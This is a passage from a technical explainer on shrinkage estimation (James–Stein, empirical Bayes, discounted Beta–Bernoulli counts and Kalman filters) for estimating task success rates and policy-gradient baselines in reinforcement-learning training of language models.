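So far, the gain has been an average over a population of tasks. In 1956, Charles Stein proved a stronger result for measurements with normal (bell-curve) noise. Suppose we measure k unknown means once each, with a noise variance of 1. The obvious estimate of each mean is its own measurement. Stein showed that when k is at least 3, another estimator has a lower total expected squared error whatever the true means are. This surprised statisticians because the plain measurements are the best unbiased estimates and, for one or two means, are admissible (*Reversing the Stein Effect*, 2012).

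In 1961 James and Stein gave a simple estimator of this kind. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, state it as follows. Pick any target t in advance, and let D be the sum of the squared distances of the measurements from t. For a measurement x,

estimate = t + (1 − (k − 2)/D) · (x − t)

If Δ is the sum of the squared distances of the *true* means from t, the total expected error is at most

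k − (k − 2)²/(k − 2 + Δ)

The measurements themselves have a total error of k, and the bound is below k for every possible Δ. With ten means that all equal t, the total error is 2 instead of 10. If each mean is one standard deviation away from t, it is at most 6.4. The reduction gets smaller as the means move further from t.

Efron and Morris show that this is the v/(v + s) rule with the weight w estimated from the data. The noise variance v is 1 and D/k estimates v + s, so (k − 2)/D estimates w. When the target is the average of the measurements instead of a number chosen in advance, k − 3 replaces k − 2.

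Their test used 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times by early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. They first transformed the averages so that the noise was nearly normal with a variance close to 1. The estimated weight on the group mean was 0.79. The total squared error on the transformed scale was 17.56 for the raw averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage gave the closer prediction for 15 of the 18 players.

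*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) repeated the exercise with 567 players from the 2005 season, using the first three months to predict the rest. Raw averages did worse than predicting the same overall mean for everyone. The best shrinkage method had about half the estimated error of the raw averages, and a version of the James–Stein rule did almost as well.

### Why the guarantee fails for pass/fail counts

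Batting averages are success rates, but Stein's theorem covers them only as far as the normal approximation holds. Efron and Morris chose players with 45 at-bats partly to make that approximation good. Brown found that a refined version of the transformation works reasonably well from about 12 at-bats upwards, provided p is above 0.15. Groups of two to eight attempts are well below 12, and hard tasks also have p below 0.15.

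No better transformation can extend the theorem to counts. Johnson's *On the Admissible Estimators for Certain Fixed Sample Binomial Problems* (1971) identified every admissible estimator of a single success rate. As Skibinsky and Rukhin restate the theorem, such an estimator gives 0 up to some count of successes, 1 from some higher count on, and a value with the form of a posterior mean in between. The raw rate is one of these estimators. It is 0 after no successes and 1 after N, and for the counts in between, a uniform distribution in that form gives S/N.

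With normal measurements, the raw estimates are admissible in one problem but not when three problems are combined. Gutmann (1982), in *Stein's Paradox is Impossible in Problems with Finite Sample Space*, proved that this cannot happen when each problem has finitely many possible outcomes. A task with N attempts has N + 1 possible success counts, so the result applies to any number of tasks. Any estimator with a lower total squared error than the raw rates for some sets of success rates has a higher one for others.

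The noise in a raw rate vanishes as p approaches 0 or 1, whereas normal noise is equally large everywhere. Consider a batch of 63 tasks that the learner can never solve and one that it solves half the time, with four attempts at each. The raw rates are exactly right on the 63, so their total expected squared error of 0.0625 comes entirely from the remaining task. The empirical Bayes rule from the worked example has a total expected squared error of about 0.11. A quarter of the time, the learner solves the solvable task exactly once in its four attempts. The rule then attributes the whole spread of the batch to noise, sets w to 1 and gives all 64 tasks an estimate of 0.004.

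If the tasks are a sample from a population with spread s, shrinkage with the right weight lowers the average error by the fraction w. Estimating m and w from the batch makes this reduction smaller. Under a normal model, Morris's formula multiplies it by (k − 3)/k for k tasks. With w = 1/3, the average error falls by 32% for 64 tasks and 21% for eight.

The James–Stein guarantee applies to total error, so it doesn't ensure a better estimate for any particular task. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) stresses this limit for companies that want to use data from old experiments to sharpen the result of one new one. Even for normal means, the theorem assumes that all errors count equally. According to Morris, it no longer holds if the error on any one mean counts even twice as much as the average.

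### Outliers, mixed batches and small batches

Efron and Morris deliberately included Roberto Clemente as an outlier because they knew he was an exceptional hitter. He was batting .400 after 45 at-bats, the rule cut this to .290, and he batted .346 for the rest of the season. On the transformed scale, he was one of three players for whom shrinkage did worse than the raw average. More generally, when one of k means is far from the others, its expected error under the James–Stein rule can reach about k/4 times that of the raw measurement.

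When a batch mixes two kinds of task, a whole group can be outliers. Suppose 56 of the 64 tasks have p = 0.5 and the other eight come from a harder source with p = 0.05. With four attempts per task, the batch mean is 0.44, v is 0.056, s is 0.022 and w is 0.72. Shrinkage lowers the batch's average MSE from 0.056 to 0.016. But the eight hard tasks get an average estimate of 0.33. Their MSE rises from 0.012 to 0.081, and a developer who checks only the batch average will not notice the increase.

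Brown's data had this structure. Pitchers, who aren't chosen for their batting, averaged .153 in the first half of the season, while all other players averaged .255. The overall mean of .240 suited neither group. Shrinkage methods that had looked interchangeable in theory gave very different results, with errors from 51% to 90% of the raw averages' error. One of the worst methods estimated s by maximum likelihood, which gave most weight to players with many at-bats. Those were mostly good hitters with similar averages, so the estimate of s was too small and the method shrank almost everyone to the mean. A training system that gives more attempts to some kinds of task than to others risks the same mistake.

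Small batches make estimates of s unreliable even when all the tasks are of one kind. If success rates follow the Beta distribution from the worked example, the true s is 0.08. An estimate from 64 tasks has a standard deviation of about 0.018, which typically puts w between 0.27 and 0.42. The average MSE stays below 0.028 across that range, so the variation in w matters little. With eight tasks, the standard deviation is about 0.05 and w typically falls between 0.17 and 0.64. Most of the gain remains at 0.17 but almost none at 0.64.

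Shrinking too little is safer than shrinking too much. Any weight between 0 and 2v/(v + s) has a lower average MSE than the raw rate, and any larger weight has a higher one. In the example the limit is 2/3. If the batch's estimate of s happens to be zero, the weight is 1 and the average MSE is 0.08, double the raw rate's.

### Better targets and limits on movement

The most effective remedy for a misleading batch mean is to shrink each estimate toward a target that depends on the task. When Brown separated pitchers from other players, predicting each group's mean cut the estimated error by 87% for pitchers and 62% for the rest, compared with raw averages in the same group. More elaborate shrinkage added little. For training tasks, the groups might be source datasets or difficulty levels. Morris describes a similar case in which the New York City Fire Department estimated false-alarm rates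 at individual alarm boxes more accurately by also using rates from the surrounding neighbourhood.

Separate group means are estimated less precisely because each comes from fewer tasks. In Morris's normal model, fitting r coefficients to k tasks multiplies the reduction in error from shrinkage by (k − r − 2)/k. For 64 tasks, this factor is 0.95 with one overall mean and 0.84 with eight group means and a shared s. In the worked example, eight groups would therefore do better than one overall mean only if they explained more than about a sixth of the true differences between tasks.

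The target can also come from a regression on features. Morris fitted a curve to Ty Cobb's batting averages over 24 seasons and shrank each average between 56% and 79% of the way towards the curve. Cobb's highest average, .420 in 1911, became .392. The same kind of regression gives a starting guess for a task the learner has never tried.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, use a machine-learning model's predictions as the targets. In a simplified normal model, they show that a feature whose correlation with the true value is ρ reduces the spread around the target from s to (1 − ρ²)s. In the worked example, a feature with a correlation of 0.7 would halve s to about 0.04, raising the weight on the target to 1/2 and reducing the average MSE from 0.027 to 0.020. The method chooses the amount of shrinkage by minimising an unbiased estimate of the error,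 which limits the harm from poor predictions by keeping the estimates closer to the data.

Another safeguard limits how far shrinkage may move an estimate from the raw value. Efron and Morris tried a cap of 0.68 standard deviations on the baseball players. In theory, this cap lowers the worst expected error for any one player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and keeps 80% of shrinkage's reduction in total error. It moved Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, close to his actual .346. However, it raised the error for Thurman Munson, who batted .178 early on and .316 afterwards, because his low early average was bad luck and the cap kept his estimate near it. The total error was about 5.8 with this cap and 4.5 with a looser one, against 5.0 for plain shrinkage.

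In the mixed batch above, the typical standard deviation of a raw rate is 0.24, so the same cap lets an estimate move at most 0.16 from the raw rate. A hard task with no successes would get an estimate of 0.16 instead of 0.32, which is still too high for p = 0.05 but much closer.

Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter limit, which is to borrow only when a statistical test shows that the bias is small. If the bias and variances are known, borrowing from even one badly biased source lowers the error, because the best weight becomes tiny. If they have to be estimated, borrowing can raise the error when the bias is large, which is why the test is needed. Four attempts at one task are too few to show that its rate is close to the batch mean, so a single task would almost never pass. The test makes more sense for a whole group of tasks, for example to decide whether tasks from a new source should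 share the old tasks' prior.

For small batches, Morris multiplies the estimated weight by (k − 3)/(k − 1) when the target is the batch mean, because errors in the estimate of s push w upwards on average. The factor is 0.97 with 64 tasks and 0.71 with eight, which also keeps w from reaching 1. A developer can instead pool results from several recent training steps to estimate s more steadily, but the learner may have been less capable when it produced the older results.

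## Keep the estimate current while the success rate changes

Extra evidence about a task's success rate can come from other tasks in the batch or from earlier attempts at the same task, although the learner has changed since those attempts. Kim and colleagues trained on 17,280 problems in batches of 128, so each problem came up about once every 135 steps. Each came up four times in the whole run, with eight attempts each time.

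### How old results mislead

Old results tend to make the estimate too low. Each update makes successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely, which tends to raise the task's success rate, as *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) notes.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times on each of four visits, and its success rate is 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and then 0.5. Pooling all 32 results gives an estimate that averages 0.35, but the current rate is 0.5. The pooled estimate has a variance of only 0.007, but its squared bias is 0.0225, so its MSE is 0.029. Using only the last eight attempts gives an MSE of 0.031, so four times as much data barely reduces the error.

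*DARE* (Zhou, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured this staleness while training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. It compared several estimates of task difficulty, including the failure rate at the previous visit and a Bayesian posterior, with the failure rate in a fresh group of attempts. Every existing method was off by more than 0.25 on average, or about two attempts in eight, and the errors began to grow after roughly 40 steps. Part of that error is noise in the fresh failure rate itself, because two fresh groups from the same learner also differed by about 0.17.

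### The discounted update

A remedy comes from research on *bandit* problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and sees results only for the option it picks. Thompson sampling, a classic method, draws a random success rate from each option's Beta posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. The posteriors narrow as results accumulate, so the algorithm reacts slowly when the true rates change.

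In *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, Raj and Kalyani (2017) multiplied all the old success and failure counts by a discount factor before adding each new result. This shrinks both counts in the same proportion, so the estimate barely moves but the posterior widens. They credited the idea of down-weighting old rewards to Garivier and Moulines, and an earlier discounted version of Thompson sampling to Gupta and colleagues. In simulations with four options whose success rates rose and fell in cycles, the average loss kept growing with ordinary Thompson sampling but stayed nearly constant with the discounted version. They used a discount factor of 0.75 for cycles of 1,000 choices and 0.40 for cycles of 100.

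Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to training tasks and call it the *discounted Beta–Bernoulli* (DBB) estimator. Each task keeps two counts, α and β, which start at 1. After a visit with S successes in N attempts,

α ← λα + S

β ← λβ + N − S

and the estimate is α/(α + β). The discount factor λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary posterior mean with every old result at full weight, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes the raw rate.

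Suppose λ is 0.5 and the learner succeeds in two of its first eight attempts at a task. Then α = 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and β = 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, so the estimate is 2.5/9, or 0.28. On the next visit the learner succeeds in four of eight attempts. This gives α = 1.25 + 4 = 5.25 and β = 3.25 + 4 = 7.25, so the estimate rises to 5.25/12.5, or 0.42, compared with a raw rate of 0.50 for the second group. In the earlier example of a task that climbs from 0.2 to 0.5, this rule has an MSE of 0.017 at the fourth visit, a little over half that of the raw rate.

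The update discounts the prior along with the data. With λ = 0.5, the prior (1, 1) becomes (½, ½) on the first visit, which gives the Jeffreys estimate. By the fourth visit it counts as only an eighth of an attempt. This fading prior suits tasks that the learner can't do at all, where a fixed target of 0.5 did badly. After four visits with 32 failures and no successes, the estimate is 0.004. Raj and Kalyani instead keep the prior outside the discount, as does *SERA* (2026), which uses discounted counts to allocate attempts. With a prior of (1, 1), the same 32 failures would then give 0.06. An undiscounted prior is useful for tasks that go unvisited for a long time, since their estimates drift back to the prior mean as the old counts fade.

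### Less noise, more lag

To see what discounting does to the error, let H be the sum of a task's two counts before a visit, and let h be the estimate they give. After discounting, the history is worth λH attempts. The new estimate is

(1 − w) · S/N + w · h, where w = λH/(λH + N)

This is the shrinkage formula from before, with the task's own history as the target and λH as the prior strength. If every visit brings N attempts, H settles where λH + N = H, so H = N/(1 − λ). Putting this into the formula for w gives w = λ, so in the long run the weight on history equals the discount factor. With N = 8 and λ = 0.5, H settles at 16, because each visit discounts the 16 to 8 and then adds 8 new attempts.

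The weight takes several visits to reach that level because the counts start small, so in a short run a high λ has a weaker effect than its value suggests.

At long-run weights, the latest group counts for 1 − λ of the estimate, the one before for (1 − λ)λ, the one before that for (1 − λ)λ², and so on. If the success rate is steady, the variances of these groups add up to

(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) times the variance of the raw rate

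If the success rate instead climbs by d between visits, the estimate trails it by dλ/(1 − λ), which is the bias. At λ = 0.5 the estimate is one visit's progress behind, and at λ = 0.75 it is three visits behind. The long-run MSE, with v for the raw rate's variance p(1 − p)/N, is then

MSE = d²λ²/(1 − λ)² + v(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

The table uses this formula for a task with p near 0.5 and eight attempts per visit. The last column shows the fastest steady increase in p at which discounting still matches the raw rate.

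| λ | Weight on history, 2nd visit | Weight on history, 4th visit | Long-run variance, as a share of the raw rate's | Lag, in visits | Largest climb per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 9 | 0.02 |

The best λ depends strongly on how fast the success rate climbs. When it climbs by 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 or 0.02 per visit, MSE is lowest at a λ of about 0.23, 0.38, 0.54 or 0.70, respectively. No success rate can climb at a constant pace for long, so these figures apply to a stretch of training, not a whole run.

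### When old data help

The steady climb is a convenient special case. A more general rule needs only the history's current error, h − p. It is the earlier break-even condition for a fixed target, with the history as the target and written in terms of the weight w:

(h − p)² < ((2 − w)/w) · v

Giving the history weight w improves the estimate as long as the history's squared error is below (2 − w)/w times v, the variance of the raw rate. With eight attempts and p = 0.5, v is 0.031, so the history may be off by up to 0.47 at w = 0.25, 0.31 at w = 0.5 and 0.23 at w = 0.75. As w approaches 1, the limit falls to 0.18, one standard deviation of the raw rate. The limits are tighter for very hard and very easy tasks because v is smaller. At p = 0.05 and w = 0.5, still with eight attempts, the history may be off by only 0.13.

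In the two-visit example, the history was 0.28 and its weight 0.36. If the true rate at the second visit was 0.5, the history was 0.22 too low, within the limit of 0.38. In that case, the estimate's expected squared error was 0.019, compared with 0.031 for the raw rate. If the true rate had risen to 0.9, the limit would have been 0.23 and the history 0.62 too low, so using the history would have made the estimate much less accurate than the raw rate.

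Early training can come close to that. In the run from *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, a task whose success rate followed the average would have gone from 0.071 at its first visit to about 0.5 at its second. With λ = 0.5, its history at the second visit would be about 0.12, which is 0.38 below its current rate and almost exactly at the break-even point. With λ = 1, the history's weight would be 0.56, and the estimate's error would be over a third higher than the raw rate's. Later in the run the average barely moved, and a high λ would probably have been better.

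A similar rule holds beyond pass/fail data. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* that, for normal means, shrinking towards a possibly biased source lowers the risk if the amount of shrinkage is within an explicit range. They choose the amount from the observed gap between the source and the data of interest.

### Measured errors in a real run

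Kim and colleagues measured how much success rates change during training and used the result to compare estimators. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO. For a random 10% of the training problems, they generated 128 extra attempts with the current model each time a problem came up, and used the share of successes as a reference rate. They did not train on these extra attempts. Each problem came up four times, which gave four reference rates to use in place of the true rates in the MSE formulas.

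| Estimator | Lowest average MSE | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted Beta–Bernoulli | 0.0083 | λ = 0.4 |
| Moving average of the task's raw rates | 0.0086 | weight of 0.3 on the previous average |
| Laplace-style smoothing, no history | 0.0108 | 0.3 added to each count |

Working backwards from the smoothing formula gives an MSE of about 0.0116 for the raw rate, so discounting removed roughly 28% of the error, the moving average 26% and smoothing alone 7%. Almost all of the gain came from the task's own history. The same calculation gives an average p(1 − p) of 0.093. This is below 0.118, the value at which smoothing with the prior (1, 1) and no history has the same MSE as the raw rate, so most problems were either very hard or very easy for this model.

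The discounted estimate beat the raw rate at every λ tested except 0.95 and 1. At λ = 0.4, it still beat the raw rate with groups of up to 16 attempts. History helps less with larger groups because the raw rate is less noisy, while the lag in the discounted estimate stays the same. The starting prior mattered little unless it was strong.

Kim and colleagues also tried an empirical Bayes prior, fitted to many problems as training went on. It beat the raw rate and had no λ to tune, but its error stayed above the discounted estimator's minimum. The batch prior contains nothing specific to the task, so it could be combined with the task's old counts, which are specific but out of date. Kim and colleagues leave this to future work.

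These errors are calculated by treating the reference rates as exact. Each reference has a standard deviation of up to 0.044, which slightly exaggerates the changes between visits and so makes the methods that use history look slightly worse. More importantly, all the rates come from one model, trained with plain GRPO for four passes. The best λ would be different for a run with more passes or a learner that improves faster.

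### Choosing the discount factor

The same paper reports results for models of three sizes, each trained with the discounted estimate at four values of λ. The table gives their average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, in percent. The average covers six benchmarks for the two larger models and five for the smallest, so the columns are not comparable with each other.

| | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 8B model |
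|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25 | **15.55** | 29.00 | 50.44 |
| λ = 0.5 | 15.47 | **29.98** | 50.61 |
| λ = 0.75 | 15.07 | 29.28 | **51.31** |
| λ = 1 | 15.02 | 26.29 | 50.20 |
| Plain GRPO | – | 26.55 | 48.99 |

The best λ rose with model size, from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75. Kim and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the training reward changed. The 1.7B model's reward kept changing throughout the run, so its old counts soon went out of date. The 8B model's reward rose within about the first third of a pass and then stayed nearly flat, so its old counts remained useful and a higher λ reduced noise.

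This fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. On the 0.6B model, 0.25 beat 0.5 by 0.08 points, which is too little to establish a best value. The 8B model's lead of 0.70 points is also modest, since repeated evaluations of a single trained model gave averages with a standard deviation of up to about half a point. The clearest result is that the 1.7B model's performance dropped at λ = 1, to slightly below plain GRPO. The error study also found no gain at λ = 1.

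Accuracy is also an indirect test of the estimate. The 1.7B model gained 3.43 points over plain GRPO at λ = 0.5, but it already gained 2.45 points at λ = 0.25, where history never had more than a quarter of the weight. Some of the improvement may come from groups with identical results, which still produce a training signal under discounting.

For models above 30 billion parameters, Kim and colleagues cautiously suggest starting with λ close to 1 on data of similar difficulty, and lower on harder data. They did not test this, and there are two reasons to doubt it. First, the average reward can stay flat while the learner is still mastering some tasks and forgetting others. Second, a λ near 1 requires success rates to be much steadier in a long run than in a short one. At λ = 0.9, the weight on history is 0.72 after four visits and keeps rising towards 0.9. At a weight of 0.9, the raw rate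 is the better estimate if the success rate changes steadily by more than 0.02 per visit.

Developers can use ordinary training logs, rather than model size, to check whether λ is too high. For each visit to a task, the log contains the old estimate h and the new raw rate. The raw rate minus h, averaged over a batch, should be close to zero. If it is repeatedly positive, h is lagging behind the current success rate. With 128 tasks and eight attempts each, the average has a standard error of at most about 0.02, so a lag of 0.05 shows up within a few batches. If h is used as a baseline, the lag also pushes the average advantage above zero.

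A developer can compute a suitable weight directly from the squared differences. Their average is the history's mean squared error, g, plus the noise v in the new raw rates, which can be estimated from the batch. As with the shared prior, the best weight is v/(v + g) and the break-even weight is twice that. For example, if the squared differences average 0.09 and v is 0.02, the best weight is 0.22 and the break-even weight is 0.44, so a λ of 0.5 would be too high in the long run. Because h depends on λ, the developer should recompute h from the logged counts for each λ under consideration.

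A single λ for the whole run is a compromise if the learner improves quickly at first and slowly later. *On Adaptive Estimation for Dynamic Bernoulli Bandits* (2017) uses forgetting factors that adjust as results come in, and Kim and colleagues name a changing λ as their next step. The number of new attempts can also vary between visits. *ReSkill* (2026), which tracks how well an agent's written skills work while the agent is still learning, sets the discount to M/(M + n) for n new attempts. With M = 8, two new attempts multiply the old counts by 0.8 and eight new attempts halve them. If n stays constant, the discounted old counts approach a total of M attempts, whatever the value of n.

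The time between visits also matters. If training reshuffles the 17,280 problems on every pass, the gap between two visits to a problem can be anything from 1 to 269 steps, but a per-visit λ applies the same discount whatever the gap. Discounting by step makes the discount depend on the gap's length. A factor of 0.995 per step compounds to about 0.5 over an average gap, 0.26 over the longest and almost 1 over the shortest.

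### Moving averages, windows and Kalman filters

The moving average in the error study is the simplest tracker. It multiplies the previous average by λ and adds 1 − λ times the new raw rate. In the long run it gives the same estimate as the discounted counts, but the two differ over the first visits. The moving average starts from the first raw rate, even if that is exactly 0, and gives history its full weight of λ at the second visit. With λ = 0.75, the discounted counts give history a weight of only 0.47 at that visit. The learner often changes most between the first and second visits, which probably explains why the moving average beat the raw rate over a narrower range of λ than the discounted counts did.

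A developer can also keep only the last m groups and weight them equally. When the success rate climbs steadily, this has the same lag and variance as discounting with λ = (m − 1)/(m + 1), so a window of three groups corresponds to λ = 0.5. Discounting needs only two stored numbers per task, but a window drops old groups completely, which is better after a sudden jump in ability.

A *Kalman filter* chooses the weight from two quantities. One is R, the noise in each new observation. The other is Q, the variance of the true rate's random change between observations. The filter stores an estimate x and its uncertainty P. At each new observation r it computes

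P ← P + Q

K = P/(P + R)

x ← x + K(r − x)

P ← (1 − K)P

The *gain*, K, is the weight on the new observation. With constant Q and R, it settles to a fixed value, and the filter becomes a moving average with λ = 1 − K. For groups of eight at p = 0.5, R is 0.031. If the success rate typically changes by 0.05 between visits, Q is 0.0025 and λ is 0.75. For changes of 0.1 and 0.2, λ is 0.57 and 0.34. These values are higher than the best λ for a steady climb with the same change per visit, because rises and falls are equally likely in the filter's model. The filter's advantage is that Q can grow with the number of steps since the last visit, which reduces the weight on history after a long gap.

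*Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known use of the filter in language-model training. It replaces GRPO's group mean with a filter that takes the 12 rewards in a group one at a time, in arbitrary order. The filter is reset for each task, so nothing carries over from earlier visits. The advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the filtered estimate at that point, divided by the square root of P.

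Because their Q is only 0.00001 and the filter starts out very uncertain, x is almost exactly the running mean of the rewards so far. The twelfth attempt's baseline is therefore nearly the ordinary group mean, but the second attempt's is the mean of only two rewards. The equations for P contain no rewards, so the divisor depends on an attempt's position in the group and is the same for every task. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than GRPO on every dataset they tried. For a one-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 2 to 5 points on arithmetic and 5 to 18 on harder word problems. They attribute the gains to a better estimate under uncertainty. But the filter uses no extra data and its last estimate nearly equals the group mean, so the changed scale of the advantages is at least as plausible an explanation.

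*EVPO* (2026) uses a gain to balance a trained critic against the batch's mean reward. A gain of 0 relies entirely on the critic, as Proximal Policy Optimization does, and a gain of 1 relies entirely on the mean. Neither is right throughout training, so the method adjusts the gain between them as training proceeds.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the lag by weighting each old answer by how much more or less likely the current learner is to produce it, so a failed answer that the learner would now rarely give counts for little. This corrects for progress directly, but it requires running the current model over every stored answer. The probability ratios behind these weights also multiply over thousands of tokens and can become extreme, so the method caps them, which brings back some bias. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026)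 groups similar tasks and lets each group share one success rate. A task that the learner last tried 200 steps ago then gets an estimate from similar tasks that it tried recently, but this risks the same bias that mixed batches caused.

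## Use the estimate as a baseline in the policy gradient

Shrinkage deliberately accepts some bias in the estimate of p. Using that estimate as the baseline b in a policy gradient does not bias the gradient, as long as no part of b depends on the attempt it applies to.

### A biased baseline need not bias the update

Subtracting the baseline b doesn't change the expected gradient, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the answers the model might give. Zeng and colleagues prove that this holds for a whole batch of tasks. The proof requires b to be independent of the answer but not to be accurate, so b can come from a prior guess, other tasks or a different model.

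A toy learner with one parameter shows the cancellation. It has two possible answers and gives the right one with probability p. If p is a logistic function of the parameter, ∇ log π is 1 − p for the right answer and −p for the wrong one. At p = 0.2, a baseline of 0.2 gives an update of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 after a success and (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04 after a failure. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. A baseline of 0.9 is far from p and gives 0.08 after a success and 0.18 after a failure, but the average is still 0.16.

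### When the attempt's own reward is in the baseline

GRPO's group mean breaks the condition, because each attempt supplies 1/N of its own baseline. The other attempts are independent of the answer, so their share averages out. The attempt's own share cancels 1/N of its reward, and the expected update shrinks to (N − 1)/N of its proper size. For the plain group mean, this holds exactly for every single attempt:

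r − S/N = (N − 1)/N · (r − mean of the other attempts)

The group mean and the leave-one-out baseline therefore give the same update, up to a constant factor. The group mean has a lower MSE, p(1 − p)/N against p(1 − p)/(N − 1), but this does not improve training.

If history or a prior has weight w in the estimate, the attempt's own share falls to (1 − w)/N, and the factor becomes 1 − (1 − w)/N. For discounted Beta–Bernoulli counts, this equals 1 − 1/(α + β). In the earlier two-visit example, the counts sum to 12.5, so the factor is 0.92.

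A factor that is the same for every task acts like a slightly lower learning rate, and Adam-family optimisers cancel most of it because they divide by the recent size of the gradient. But the factor is harmful in at least three situations.

When w differs between tasks, the factor does too, and it gives more weight to tasks with more history. The ratio between two tasks' factors cannot exceed N/(N − 1), which is about 1.14 with eight attempts but 2 with two attempts.

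Another is division by an estimated standard deviation. Let A₁ be the average advantage of a success and A₀ that of a failure. Since ∇ log π averages zero over all answers, the total push from right answers and the total push from wrong ones are equal and opposite. It follows that

expected update for a task = (A₁ − A₀) · ∇p

where ∇p is the direction that raises the task's success rate. An independent baseline gives A₁ − A₀ = 1 for every task. GRPO gives these values:

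| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four attempts | 1.62 | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Eight attempts | 1.86 | 2.11 | 2.47 |
| True p and true standard deviation | 2.00 | 2.50 | 4.59 |

With two attempts, the standard deviation is 0.5 whenever the results differ, so dividing by it gives all tasks equal weight. With eight attempts, the division gives a task at p = 0.05 a third more weight than one at p = 0.5, so training no longer maximises the average success rate. Zeng and colleagues leave out the division, citing evidence that it biases the objective without improving results.

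Clipping also breaks the cancellation. Training systems often take several gradient steps on the same attempts. GRPO uses the clipped objective from Proximal Policy Optimization, which stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by a set margin, often about 20%, and stops pushing it down after a similar fall. The proof holds only if every answer's push counts in full, so from the second step on, even an independent baseline can shift the average update.

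Excluding each attempt from its own baseline removes the own-reward effect, and this is as easy for a shrunken estimate as for a mean. With discounted counts, the baseline for an attempt with reward r is (α − r)/(α + β − 1). In the two-visit example, α is 5.25 and β is 7.25, so the baseline is 0.37 for each success and 0.46 for each failure, instead of 0.42 for every attempt.

### The most a better baseline can do

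As before, the average squared advantage with an independent baseline is

E[(r − b)²] = p(1 − p) + MSE(b)

The leave-one-out mean has an MSE of p(1 − p)/(N − 1), which brings the total to p(1 − p) · N/(N − 1). A perfect baseline removes the MSE, which is 1/N of the total, or 50% for two attempts, 25% for four, 12.5% for eight and 6% for sixteen. Averaging a group of N attempts with the leave-one-out baseline is therefore as noisy as averaging N − 1 attempts with the true p.

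A real estimator achieves only part of this. If it cuts the baseline's MSE by some fraction, it cuts the total by that fraction divided by N. In the worked batch, with four attempts per task, the best shrinkage towards the batch mean lowers the MSE by about 40%, so the total falls by about 10%.

The ceiling assumes that the length of the gradient is unrelated to the reward, which is far from true for the toy learner. Its update varied between 0.04 and 0.64 with the correct baseline of 0.2, but only between 0.08 and 0.18 with the absurd one of 0.9. The right answer's gradient is four times as long as the wrong one's, so keeping the advantage of a success small makes the update vary less. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (Yu, Kothawade and colleagues, 2025) gives the best constant baseline as the average reward weighted by the squared length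 of each attempt's gradient. For the toy learner it is 1 − p, or 0.8. Measuring the gradient's length for every attempt takes a lot of computation, so developers use p instead.

The baseline also doesn't reduce the noise that comes from sampling the tasks in the batch. Where that noise is large, it reduces total gradient noise by a fraction smaller than 1/N.

### Shrinking towards the rest of the batch

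The baseline of Zeng and colleagues combines the empirical Bayes weight with the independence condition. For one attempt at one of k tasks, the computation runs as follows:

1. Take the raw rate of the other N − 1 attempts at the same task.
2. Take the average raw rate of the other k − 1 tasks.
3. Estimate the weight w from the results of those other tasks.
4. Set b to (1 − w) times the task's rate plus w times the batch's rate.

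The baseline leaves out data at two levels, the attempt and the whole task, and none of its components use the attempt's own reward. The update therefore stays unbiased, whatever the value of w.

The best w differs slightly from the earlier v/(v + s), where v is the noise in a raw rate and s is the spread of the true rates. The task's own rate now comes from N − 1 attempts, so its noise is v′ = v · N/(N − 1). The batch mean misses the task's p by s on average (in squared terms), and by a little more because it comes from only k − 1 noisy tasks. Minimising the resulting MSE gives

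w = (k − 1)/k · v′/(v′ + s)

This result does not assume any particular distribution of success rates. For 64 tasks with four attempts each, if v = 0.04 and s = 0.08, then v′ is 0.053 and the best weight is 0.39.

The training code has to estimate v′ and s. Like the shortcut described earlier, the published recipe uses the whole variance of the raw rates as the spread, which gives 0.12 in this batch instead of 0.08. It also estimates the noise as v instead of v′. The plug-in weight is then about 0.98 × 0.04/(0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25, so the method shrinks too little.

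The plug-in weight gives the baseline an MSE of 0.035, only slightly above the 0.032 at the best weight. The leave-one-out mean has an MSE of 0.053. In general, the plug-in weight lies between half the best weight and (N − 1)/N of it, so it keeps at least three quarters of the possible reduction in MSE. A developer can get the rest by subtracting v from the variance of the raw rates, as in the worked example, and using v′ for the noise.

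Yu and colleagues do subtract the noise, but their learner chooses schedules for an image generator. The generator turns random noise into a picture over a series of steps, and the schedule decides how to space those steps. The learner proposes a whole schedule for each request, and its reward is a score for the finished image. Their baseline also mixes a leave-one-out mean for the request with a batch mean. They prove that it has a lower expected error than the leave-one-out mean for any number of attempts. The proof assumes that the rewards and the differences between requests both follow normal distributions, which pass/fail rewards do not.

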